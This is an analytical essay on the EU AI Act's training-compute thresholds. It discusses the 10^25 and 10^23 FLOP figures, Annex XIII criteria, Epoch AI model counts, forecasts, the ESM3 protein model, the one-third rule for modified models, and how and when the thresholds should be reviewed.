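A widely used model can do harm without being especially capable. A slight political bias, for example, may have a trivial effect on one person but a significant one across millions. The Joint Research Centre's study of "reach" proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model and excluding those who only read or see its output.

Each company that hosts a model would report monthly how many users sent the model more than a set number of requests. For services without registration, the company would count IP addresses instead. Companies that connect their own software to a model would also report, because counting only these companies as users would miss most of the people who use their software. The Commission would then add up the figures for each model.

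The study suggests that reach should become relevant when a model has millions of users. Companies would have to report once they had thousands of users, a requirement that might cover hundreds of companies. These figures are guesses, because there is little public information on how many people in the EU use each model. Downloads and media mentions are no substitute for user counts, and surveys would not work well because people often don't know which model they are using.

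User numbers are unavailable before release, when a provider could still change or delay the model. There is also a legal difficulty, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, while the study focuses mainly on harm from models that may lack them. The study does not settle whether the Act lets the Commission require the monthly reports. User numbers make more sense as one factor in a wider assessment than as a separate threshold.

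### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Act already allows for such an assessment. When the Commission designates an individual model as carrying systemic risk, it must take account of seven criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related figures such as the cost, time or energy that training required
- the types of input and output, including specific ones such as biological sequences
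- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Commission must presume to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The criterion on benchmarks is broad. In its summary, Austria's communications regulator, RTR, includes how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how independently it can act and which tools it can use. None of the criteria expressly covers a model's tendency to cause harm, so safety benchmarks seem to have a weaker legal basis than capability tests.

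The Annex contains no numbers apart from the 10,000 business users, and it does not say how much weight each criterion should have. That suits a decision about one model, but a company could not use the list to work out for itself which class it is in.

### Do reasoning models make training compute obsolete?

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Giving it more time, and so more compute, often improves the answer. None of this compute counts towards the threshold, because the recital covers only activities before deployment.

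Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of training will become less effective if companies make progress without larger pre-training runs. Caputo wrote in early 2025, after reports that several leading companies were disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs. The objection requires only that companies have another way to make models more capable, even if pre-training has not reached a limit.

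Part of what makes reasoning models better counts toward the threshold, because developers use additional training before release, often reinforcement learning, to teach models to reason. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. They estimate that one common form of such training, fine-tuning on example answers, took about 1% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

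These operations can improve a model much more than the same number of operations in pre-training. In one experiment, extra training that used about 2% of a small model's original compute raised its score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. A threshold that treats all operations alike would count this as an increase of only about 2%.

Compute at the time of use is harder to include in a legal threshold. The same model may run for a few seconds for one customer and for hours for another, so it has no single total to measure. Capability tests have a similar problem, because results depend on how long the model is allowed to run. In the benchmark study, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, near the bottom of the table, because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering.

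Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider compute the best available measure before release. They argue that techniques applied after pre-training work only on a model with enough pre-training, and that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models. They also say that compute thresholds would stop working if companies kept improving old models with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, though they admit that a year earlier they would not have predicted the shift towards post-training.

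Their argument about pre-training supports the lower threshold better than the higher one. They cite research suggesting that reasoning across a range of tests improves markedly at about 1.6 billion parameters. In the Commission's examples, models of about that size took between 1.6 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than 4% of the higher threshold of 10^25. However, larger models still seem to reason more flexibly across different subjects.

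The objection is therefore stronger against the assumption that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is not among the most capable than against the assumption that a model trained with far more probably has advanced capabilities. Compute can still work as an early filter, provided the Commission uses its power to designate models that the filter misses.

### ESM3, a biology model far below the threshold

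Some models may be dangerous because they are specialised. ESM3, for example, is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is available to download, while the two larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that ESM3's provider should have the same duties as providers of the most advanced language models. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They describe these judgements as subjective and cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much risk in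 practice.

They put the training compute of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. That looks too high, because the standard formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion training tokens they report. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable model is below even the 10^23 threshold for GPAI models, contrary to what Qureshi and colleagues say.

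Compute is one obstacle to classifying ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. Another is that the Act applies this category only to GPAI models, even when a model is designated under Annex XIII. ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, performs many different tasks with proteins, and can be part of many other products, all of which support counting it as a GPAI model. The Annex's mention of biological sequences also suggests that lawmakers had such models in mind.

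But the Commission's criterion requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 does none of these. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" among those normally out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

A direct test of generality might not help either. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing models in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. It sets no pass mark and leaves open how to combine the results, a choice that could decide whether a specialised model counts as general-purpose.

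Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth. Its ordinary average is 0.7, but its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is 0.3. A model that works only with proteins would probably do badly in several areas and so get a low overall score by either method.

Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not be enough to bring ESM3 into the upper class. The Commission would first have to accept that a model can be general-purpose within biology alone.

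## Where should the number be set?

The right threshold depends on which models the heavier duties should reach. If they should reach only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, 10^25 FLOP was already too low by mid-2025, but 10^26 would have been too high for the training runs known at the time. If they should reach every model above a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall over time, because developers need less and less computation to reach that level. If they should reach only as many models as the AI Office can examine, the threshold depends on the office's staff and how closely they examine each model.

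The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should mainly cover those models. It doesn't specify how many models that is.

### How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP?

The fullest public count, published by Epoch AI in mid-2025, lists 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 are probably below that figure, but Epoch cannot rule them out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative. Epoch thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below 10^26.

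The list predates GPT-5, Grok 4 and everything released since, so the totals for December 2026 are almost certainly higher. No newer full count appears to be public. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

Few developers publish their training compute, and Epoch has high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 models. For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and infers from their performance and their makers' resources that they passed 10^25. Where it can, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six models on the list have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less, so small errors could put several of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

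The count under the Act could also differ from Epoch's. The Commission treats a provider's later updates as part of the same model, whereas Epoch lists o1 and o3 separately even though OpenAI probably built them on other large models. Epoch's list also covers models worldwide, while the Act applies only to those that a company puts on the EU market.

| Threshold | Models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list | Their developers |
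|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2, one of them doubtful | xAI, perhaps Anthropic |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 12, plus up to 8 that have no figure | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Zhipu |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, plus up to 22 doubtful cases | Those six, and Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco |

Mistral is the only European developer on the list. Epoch estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, both with low precision. If the estimates were 2.2 times too high, even the larger model would fall just under the 10^25 threshold. If the threshold were 3 × 10^25 or higher, no European company on the list would have had the heavier duties.

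### How the forecasts fared

In 2025, several groups tried to predict how many models would exceed compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to project the number that would pass 10^25 FLOP over the following year. Kumar and Manning (2025) looked further ahead in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) focused on 10^26 FLOP.

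| Forecast | Prediction | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 | 33 in mid-2025, plus up to 22 doubtful cases |
| Epoch AI | About 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, and about 30 by the start of 2027 | At least 3, one of them doubtful |
| Kumar and Manning | 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 | Too early to judge |

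The range from Erben and colleagues was too wide to be much help in choosing a threshold. The mid-2025 count was near the bottom of it. Even if all 22 doubtful cases belonged above 10^25, the total would have had to grow 36-fold in about a year to reach 2,007, and nothing suggests that it did. When the Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026, Borak put the number of companies at more than 30, and some of those had only ordinary GPAI models.

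Kumar and Manning's range looks more plausible. Epoch's 33 models appeared at a rate of roughly 15 a year over a little more than two years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 new models a year from mid-2025, and reaching 306 would take nearly 80. The April 2026 press report that tens of models were about to pass the threshold suggests at least the lower rate.

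Epoch's forecast of how many models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP seems to have been too high, though the evidence is thin. It projected 10 to 80 such models by the start of 2027, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies kept up with the leaders. But the largest training run Epoch knew of in September 2026 was barely larger than Grok-3's, from February 2025. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year after Grok-3, they would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

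Either companies trained few models at that scale or they kept quiet about them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports the first explanation, reporting that large developers spent heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods before committing to long, costly runs.

### The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues advise raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and aiming it at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their main reason is that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. GPT-4, for example, was among the most advanced models in 2023 and no longer is, but its training compute, which Epoch estimates at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, will always exceed the current threshold.

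They also argue that officials could examine a short list of models properly, and that a low threshold could keep smaller developers and research institutions from bringing models to market. They think compute suits this purpose because it can identify the largest current models even as the compute needed for any particular ability changes.

On the data from mid-2025, however, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered two known models, rather than the 10 to 20 they aimed for. A threshold of about 3 × 10^25 would have come much closer, covering between 12 and 20.

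Their figure makes more sense as a bet that training compute would keep growing. If Epoch's forecast of 10 models by 2026 and 30 by 2027 had been right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered about the intended number during 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about 17 months of growth.

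Negotiators chose 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the threshold rose fivefold a year to match growth in training compute, it would reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, two and a half times the largest known training run. Following the trend alone could therefore produce a threshold that no known model exceeds.

A higher threshold might also miss some of the most capable models. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, although xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model. If a rival model matched Grok 4 with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 would cover Grok 4 but not the rival.

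Erben and colleagues write that there is no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the goal is to cover more than the very top models. They leave the exact number of models to a market analysis. They see more efficient training as a reason to lower the threshold, and limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with AI as reasons to raise it. Nobody can weigh these reasons precisely, because experiments on efficiency at the largest scale cost too much and researchers still understand little about how capability turns into systemic risk.

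### The case for keeping 10^25 or going lower

On one view, the threshold should depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against other models, because a model doesn't become less capable when someone trains a bigger one. If GPT-4o could help with a cyberattack in 2024, it can still do so after its successors appear.

Erben and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that defences improve too, sometimes with the help of newer AI models, so an ability that was once dangerous may stop being dangerous. That is reasonable in principle, but it has to be shown for each danger. The argument is also weaker for models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot withdraw them. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, open models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose the heavier duties and regain the exemptions from documentation.

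In mid-2025, none of the models from OpenAI, Google or Meta for which Epoch gives a figure exceeded 10^26. The largest was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25. On those figures, a threshold of 10^26 would also have freed three of the world's best-resourced developers from the heavier duties, unless the Commission designated their models one by one.

Setting the threshold below 10^25 FLOP makes sense if the goal is to catch a fixed level of capability. If training became twice as efficient every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 three years later. A threshold of 10^25 would then miss most new models with that ability.

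Epoch's test of its own method provides slight evidence of this effect. DeepSeek trained its V2 model with about 10^24 FLOP, but the model's benchmark scores were typical of one trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it in the upper class. Qwen's gap is within the method's usual error, but DeepSeek's is well outside it. Epoch's 33 models do not include DeepSeek-V3, which comfortably beat GPT-4o in the benchmark study's worked example.

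A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would have added Alibaba, through Qwen-2.5 72B, and Meta's older Llama 3 70B. Including DeepSeek-V2 would require a threshold below 10^24. Each step down also brings in older, weaker models that needed a lot of compute only because their developers trained them less efficiently. Erben and colleagues therefore treat a lower threshold as a last resort. They say lawmakers could limit it to models developed after a certain date, but think this would complicate the rules considerably.

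The Commission's power to designate individual models seems a better way to deal with efficient models, but it works only if the AI Office notices them.

### How many models can the AI Office examine?

The unit that enforces the rules for the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe gave a similar figure of 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 in the AI Office.

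A staff of 36 would provide about one official for each of the 33 models on Epoch's list, or two to four per model if there were only 10 to 20. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. With 160 staff, each official would still have about two models if the total had reached the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

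These ratios support hiring more staff more strongly than they support raising the threshold. Chapter V doesn't require the AI Office to examine every model in the upper class, and the provider's duties apply whether or not an official looks at the model. The Office can inspect the most worrying models closely and check only the paperwork for the rest, much as tax authorities audit a small share of returns.

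Tying the threshold to staff numbers would also have the odd effect of making a cut in the Office's budget a reason to free some companies from their duties. Capacity matters more for work the Office cannot avoid, such as reading notifications and answering providers who argue that their model doesn't belong in the higher tier.

### Why the threshold for GPAI models is 10^23

The Commission faced a similar choice over the lower threshold, the one for GPAI models. Its draft guidelines of April 2025 set it at 10^22 FLOP, and the final version three months later raised it to 10^23.

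Both figures, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, come from Recital 98 of the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count as general. To turn this into one number, the European Commission looked at how much compute developers typically use for models of about that size. By the usual formula, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and 10^23 is enough for about 17 trillion, so choosing between them meant deciding how much data is "large".

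The Commission explains the change in a footnote. Several of the draft's reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. The examples in the final guidelines took between about 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the new threshold is near the bottom of that range.

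This is a sensible way to spare universities paperwork, but it doesn't show how much compute makes a model general-purpose. The Act's definition depends on what a model can do, and a model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP has the same abilities whether a university or a company made it. The threshold can also miss well-known products. Epoch notes that Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from text, was reportedly trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, so it could count as a GPAI model only as an exception.

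The figure may also become outdated in the opposite way to 10^25. Developers now train small models on far more data than they used to, which raises their training compute. One of the Commission's examples is already above the threshold with 600 million parameters, well short of the billion in the recital. If the trend continues, the criterion will cover ever smaller models unless the Commission raises the threshold.

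In May 2025, Epoch counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23, a total that seems to include the uncertain cases. Far fewer have had to meet the duties so far. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers at a Dublin laboratory found 39 of the training content summaries that every GPAI provider must publish, and thought another 20 were missing. They left out older models, whose providers have until August 2027, and some summaries cover a whole family of models.

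### When does a modified model count as a new one?

For companies that modify someone else's model, the Commission set the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute rather than at a fixed amount. A proportion makes sense because the same amount of extra training could transform a small model but barely affect a huge one.

A software company that spends 10^25 FLOP adapting Llama 3.1 405B can estimate the original compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because Meta published the model's size and the number of training tokens. The threshold is a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company's own training is below it, so the company remains an ordinary customer. If Meta had kept those details secret and the company could not estimate the compute, the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply. The same work would then be about three times the threshold,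 and the company would have the full duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

So a customer's legal position can depend on what the developer discloses. For any original model above 10^25 FLOP, the fallback is stricter than one third of the model's actual training compute, and the gap grows as that compute increases. The stricter fallback guards against companies choosing not to ask for the figure, but it also penalises those that asked and got no answer.

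If the Commission raised the main threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to reduce the burden, some companies that modify models would take on new duties. Models between the two figures would leave the systemic-risk class. For a company that modifies one of them without knowing its original compute, the threshold for becoming a provider would then drop from a third of 10^25 FLOP to a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A company that used 10^24 FLOP for the modification has no provider duties under the current threshold, but would have the basic ones under the higher threshold.

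The one-third threshold is also a rough guide to how much a model has changed. It would not capture extra training like that in the experiment described earlier, which greatly improved a small model's mathematics using about 2% of its original compute. Another JRC study proposes judging modified models by how their behaviour changes. This would fit the Act's purpose better but would require testing both versions.

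## When and by what rule should the number be reviewed?

The AI Act sets no date for reviewing the 10^25 threshold. The Commission must change it "when necessary", and people who want a change disagree about whether it should go up or down. Reviewing it twice a year, or sooner after a surprise, seems better than using an automatic formula, because a formula would depend on training runs whose size companies rarely disclose. But a change can take longer than six months to become law, and the Act has no transition rules for the models a change would affect.

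### The Act's calendar leaves out the threshold

The Act requires regular reviews of many other things. The review clause, in the European Commission's *Article 112*, sets these deadlines among others:

| What the Commission must review | First deadline | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | 2025 | Every year |
| Transparency duties for AI systems; the system of supervision | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
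| The AI Office's powers and resources | 2 August 2028 | No |
| The Act as a whole | 2 August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement of the Act | 2 August 2031 | No |
| The thresholds in Article 51 | None | – |

The 2029 report on the whole Act will presumably cover Article 51, but it will come more than five and a half years after negotiators chose the number. If training compute grew fivefold every year over that period, it would end up about 9,000 times higher.

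The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended the articles on either side of the review clause but not the clause itself. It also restated a slightly earlier deadline for the Commission to report on its power to change the threshold. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The report is due at least nine months before the five years end, so by about the end of October 2028. It would be a natural place to explain why the Commission had or had not changed the number, though the Act doesn't require that explanation.

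The European Commission has promised to review its July 2025 guidelines, including the 10^23 threshold and the one-third rule for modified models, but only "as soon as it becomes necessary", again without a date. The Commission's planned 2026 review of the main threshold has no legal deadline either.

The guidelines can change what counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, though not the figure itself. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a small model from one that took 10^26. At present it can leave out the compute used to train the larger model. If the Commission removed that exemption, the small model would be far above the threshold. A review of the number should therefore also cover the counting rules.

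### Up or down?

The two examples of technical progress in Article 51(3) support moving the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because each operation costs less and developers can afford larger training runs.

Small differences in these rates soon add up. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 and applies several yearly rates for three years.

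| What the threshold follows | Yearly change | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | 4 times higher | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The largest training runs | 5 times higher | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A fixed level of capability | 2 times lower | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| A fixed level of capability | 3 times lower | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

The growth rates for training runs, four- to fivefold a year, come from Erben and colleagues. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate is at the top of that range. The two efficiency rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured efficiency well for the largest models. A threshold that follows the largest runs is between about 500 and 3,400 times one that holds capability constant, depending on the rates.

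Erben and colleagues believe that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, though they call the uncertainty high. If they are right, efficiency improves by less than four- or fivefold a year, and a threshold based on constant capability would still be above roughly 10^23 FLOP in December 2026. Better evidence would require costly experiments that train large models with and without a given technique, and Erben and colleagues ask whether the enforcement authorities could fund some. Even good measurements would not make forecasting easy, because algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

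Lowering the upper threshold so that it always matches the same capability would eventually undo the Act's two-class structure. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP by early 2028. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its threshold for calling a model general-purpose, so almost every GPAI model would then have the heavier duties.

Keeping the number at 10^25 would also raise the level of capability at which models reach the threshold. With the same tripling, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be about as capable as one trained three years earlier with 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

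The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the leading models, which is a reason to adjust the threshold as those models change, but not to raise it by a set percentage every year. If the best models improve through better algorithms while training runs stay the same size, competitors will probably need about as much compute as before to match them. The largest known training run grew by less than 10% between February 2025 and September 2026, which supports little or no increase in the threshold for that period.

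Industry groups have pushed for a higher threshold. In November 2025 the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Omnibus proposal had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). The threshold's age is a reason to change it, but not necessarily to raise it, since someone worried about small, efficient models could also call it outdated and want it lowered.

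### Four rules for updating the number

The Commission could keep the number fixed, review it on set dates, review it after particular events, or tie it to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues discuss the last option, using the example of a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run.

The next table compares the rules using a specific version of each. The twice-yearly review doubles the threshold each time, because Erben and colleagues say a six-month cycle would have to allow for twofold growth in training compute. The event-triggered review raises the threshold tenfold after a known training run exceeds ten times the threshold. GPT-4 is the reference for 2023. One column for 2028 assumes that the largest run remains at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the other assumes that it grows fivefold a year from the end of 2026.

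| Rule (all figures in FLOP) | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028, no growth | End of 2028, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Twice-yearly review that doubles it | 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 10^28 | 10^28 |
| Tenfold rise after an event | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^28 |
| One-tenth of the largest known run | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
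| *Largest known run, for comparison* | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives a rough idea of which models each rule would have covered at that time.

| Rule | Models covered in mid-2025 | What a provider can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 33, plus up to 22 doubtful cases | The number, until someone changes the rule |
| Twice-yearly review that doubles it | At least 2, one of them doubtful | The dates; the result too, but only if reviewers always double it |
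| Tenfold rise after an event | 2, one of them doubtful | The size of the change but not its date |
| One-tenth of the largest known run | 3 to 11 with an estimate, plus up to 8 without one | The formula, but not the size of competitors' training runs |

A fixed number is the easiest rule to plan around, but it covers more models every year. The Commission also cannot decide never to revisit the number, because it has a duty to act "when necessary."

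With scheduled reviews, companies know when a decision is coming but not what it will be. Making the result automatic would remove that uncertainty, but the threshold could end up far too high. The doubling rule, for example, would have put it above every known training run by the end of 2026. Reviewers aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models in mid-2025 would have chosen about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A schedule is therefore useful only if reviewers look at fresh evidence each time. Companies may also time their projects around the review dates, or disclose information selectively to influence the outcome.

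**Reviews after events** are the closest of the four to the present law, since "when necessary" implies responding to developments. The Act doesn't define those developments, and they can support either raising or lowering the threshold. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek released its V3 model, whose high scores and apparently modest training compute suggested that the threshold was too high to catch some very capable models. Less than two months later, xAI released Grok-3. Its estimated training compute was 46 times the threshold, which suggested that the number was far too low to single out the largest models. Either release could reasonably have prompted a review, but it could not have determined the result.

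A formula removes most of the discretion but gives individual companies considerable influence over the threshold. In mid-2025 the one-tenth rule would have set it at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP because of Grok-3. Without Grok-3, the rule would have relied on Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 and given 1.5 × 10^25. Without either model, the threshold could have fallen to about 6.4 × 10^24, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. A company could help its competitors out of the upper class by announcing a very large run, or keep them in it by not disclosing the run.

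Using several models would make the formula steadier. The geometric mean of the estimates for Grok-3, Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would give a threshold of 1.6 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues likewise suggest using the overall trend among leading models, which they consider more robust than using the single largest run. Neither version would account for better algorithms, which let smaller runs produce equally capable models.

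The Commission could calculate such a formula more accurately than outsiders can, because providers that notify it of a model above the threshold should report their compute to two significant figures. But those reports don't cover every training run worldwide, and companies couldn't check the resulting number unless the Commission published the figures behind it.

The formula would work better as a starting point for a scheduled review than as the rule itself. If the review departed from it, the Commission could explain why, and companies would have some basis for predicting the next decision. Bertuzzi describes the threshold as an early test of how adaptable rules fit with legal predictability, and this arrangement would give up some adaptability and some predictability.

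### What should a twice-yearly review consider?

Erben and colleagues recommend that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with advice from technical experts. Each review would consider:

- how many models exceed the current threshold
- how much more capable recent models have become
- how much more efficient training has become

The authority could also call an extra review after an important development. In their detailed discussion, they tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body to a fixed cycle. Permanent staff would learn more about the subject than a committee that meets occasionally, and could respond faster. But companies might face new duties without warning. The two approaches can be combined if staff follow the evidence all year and publish a conclusion every six months.

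The first item on the list is by far the easiest to measure, because providers must notify the Commission when their models pass 10^25 FLOP. It might therefore dominate the reviews. A growing number of models above the threshold looks like a reason to raise it, while the efficiency evidence for lowering it is hard to gather and incomplete.

Safety tests could add to this imbalance. Erben and colleagues say the threshold should rise if tests consistently find little risk in the models it covers. For models that do show significant risks, they ask only for thorough documentation. But providers of models below the threshold have no duty under Article 55 to test them for systemic risk, so a review that relied mainly on required tests would have little evidence about dangerous models below it. The AI Office could correct for this by testing a few efficient models just below the threshold before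 each review.

Six months is also short by the standards of EU law. A delegated act changing the threshold can take effect only after Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, unless both say earlier that they won't. Under the European Union's amended text, either can extend that period by another three months. Even if the Commission adopted an act on the day of a review, the new threshold might not apply until the next review.

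Reviewers would therefore have to look further ahead than Erben and colleagues assume. To remain suitable for six months after a three- to six-month wait, a threshold would have to allow for nine to twelve months of growth. At four- to fivefold a year, it would have to rise roughly three to five times instead of two. A forecast that far ahead could easily overshoot, as the doubling rule did. It seems wiser to review the evidence twice a year but change the law only when the number is clearly wrong. Erben and colleagues mention a minimum period between changes as a way to provide stability, along with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

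### What would happen to models already in the upper class?

Suppose a provider notified the Commission of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold later rose to 10^26. The model would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but if its capabilities still matched those of the most advanced models, it would legally remain a model with systemic risk.

This could also produce an odd result for new models. The European Commission reads the Act as requiring companies to notify it only when a model is presumed to qualify for the heavier duties. After the increase, a company could release a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP that matched the best available without having to tell the Commission about it. The heavier duties would still apply, but the company would have to recognise for itself that the model was good enough to qualify.

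It is unclear how the heavier duties would end for an older model that had fallen behind. The Act could be read to end them automatically once the model no longer has high-impact capabilities and no presumption applies, or to require a decision from the Commission. Providers can argue when they notify a model that it doesn't belong in the class, and providers of individually designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months. Neither procedure clearly fits a provider that notified a model two years ago without objecting.

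The Act also doesn't say what would happen to matters still open when a model leaves the class, such as an investigation into a serious incident that occurred while the heavier duties applied. The Commission could settle much of this in the delegated act. Listing the models that leave the class, with a date for each, would be clearer than leaving each provider to work out its own position.

### What if the threshold fell?

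Lowering the threshold would create more urgent problems. If the Commission reduced it to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that already had a model on the market trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have at most two weeks to notify the Commission once the new number applied. In the Commission's view, the heavier duties begin as soon as a model meets the conditions for the upper class, so they would start before the notification was due.

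The Act gives extra time to comply to models that were on the market before August 2025. A model released in 2026 would not get that time, even if it entered the systemic-risk class only because the law later changed.

A new threshold is even harder to apply to models in training, because the heavier duties cover the whole lifecycle from the start of the main training run. If the threshold fell halfway through a run, it would be too late for the provider to assess the risks before the run began. The provider would also have to decide whether to finish the run as planned, stop below the new threshold, or accept the extra duties.

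The Commission faced a similar problem when the duties first applied in August 2025. It expected providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify it within two weeks, and asked those expecting difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. Providers of models already on the market did not have to retrain them to undo past actions where that was impossible, but they had to disclose and justify the gaps in their copyright policies and training summaries.

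Those arrangements would be a reasonable model for introducing a lower threshold, but they applied to the start of the duties, not to later changes in the threshold. They also appeared in guidelines, which cannot suspend a duty in the Act, so a later starting date in the delegated act would protect companies better than a promise of lenient enforcement.

### How much notice do developers need?

Developers make some decisions months before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that companies plan infrastructure 3 to 12 months before a training run and design the model 1 to 3 months before it. The run usually takes 2 to 6 months. A project can therefore take 5 to 18 months from first planning to the end of training, and a twice-yearly review could change the threshold more than once during a longer project.

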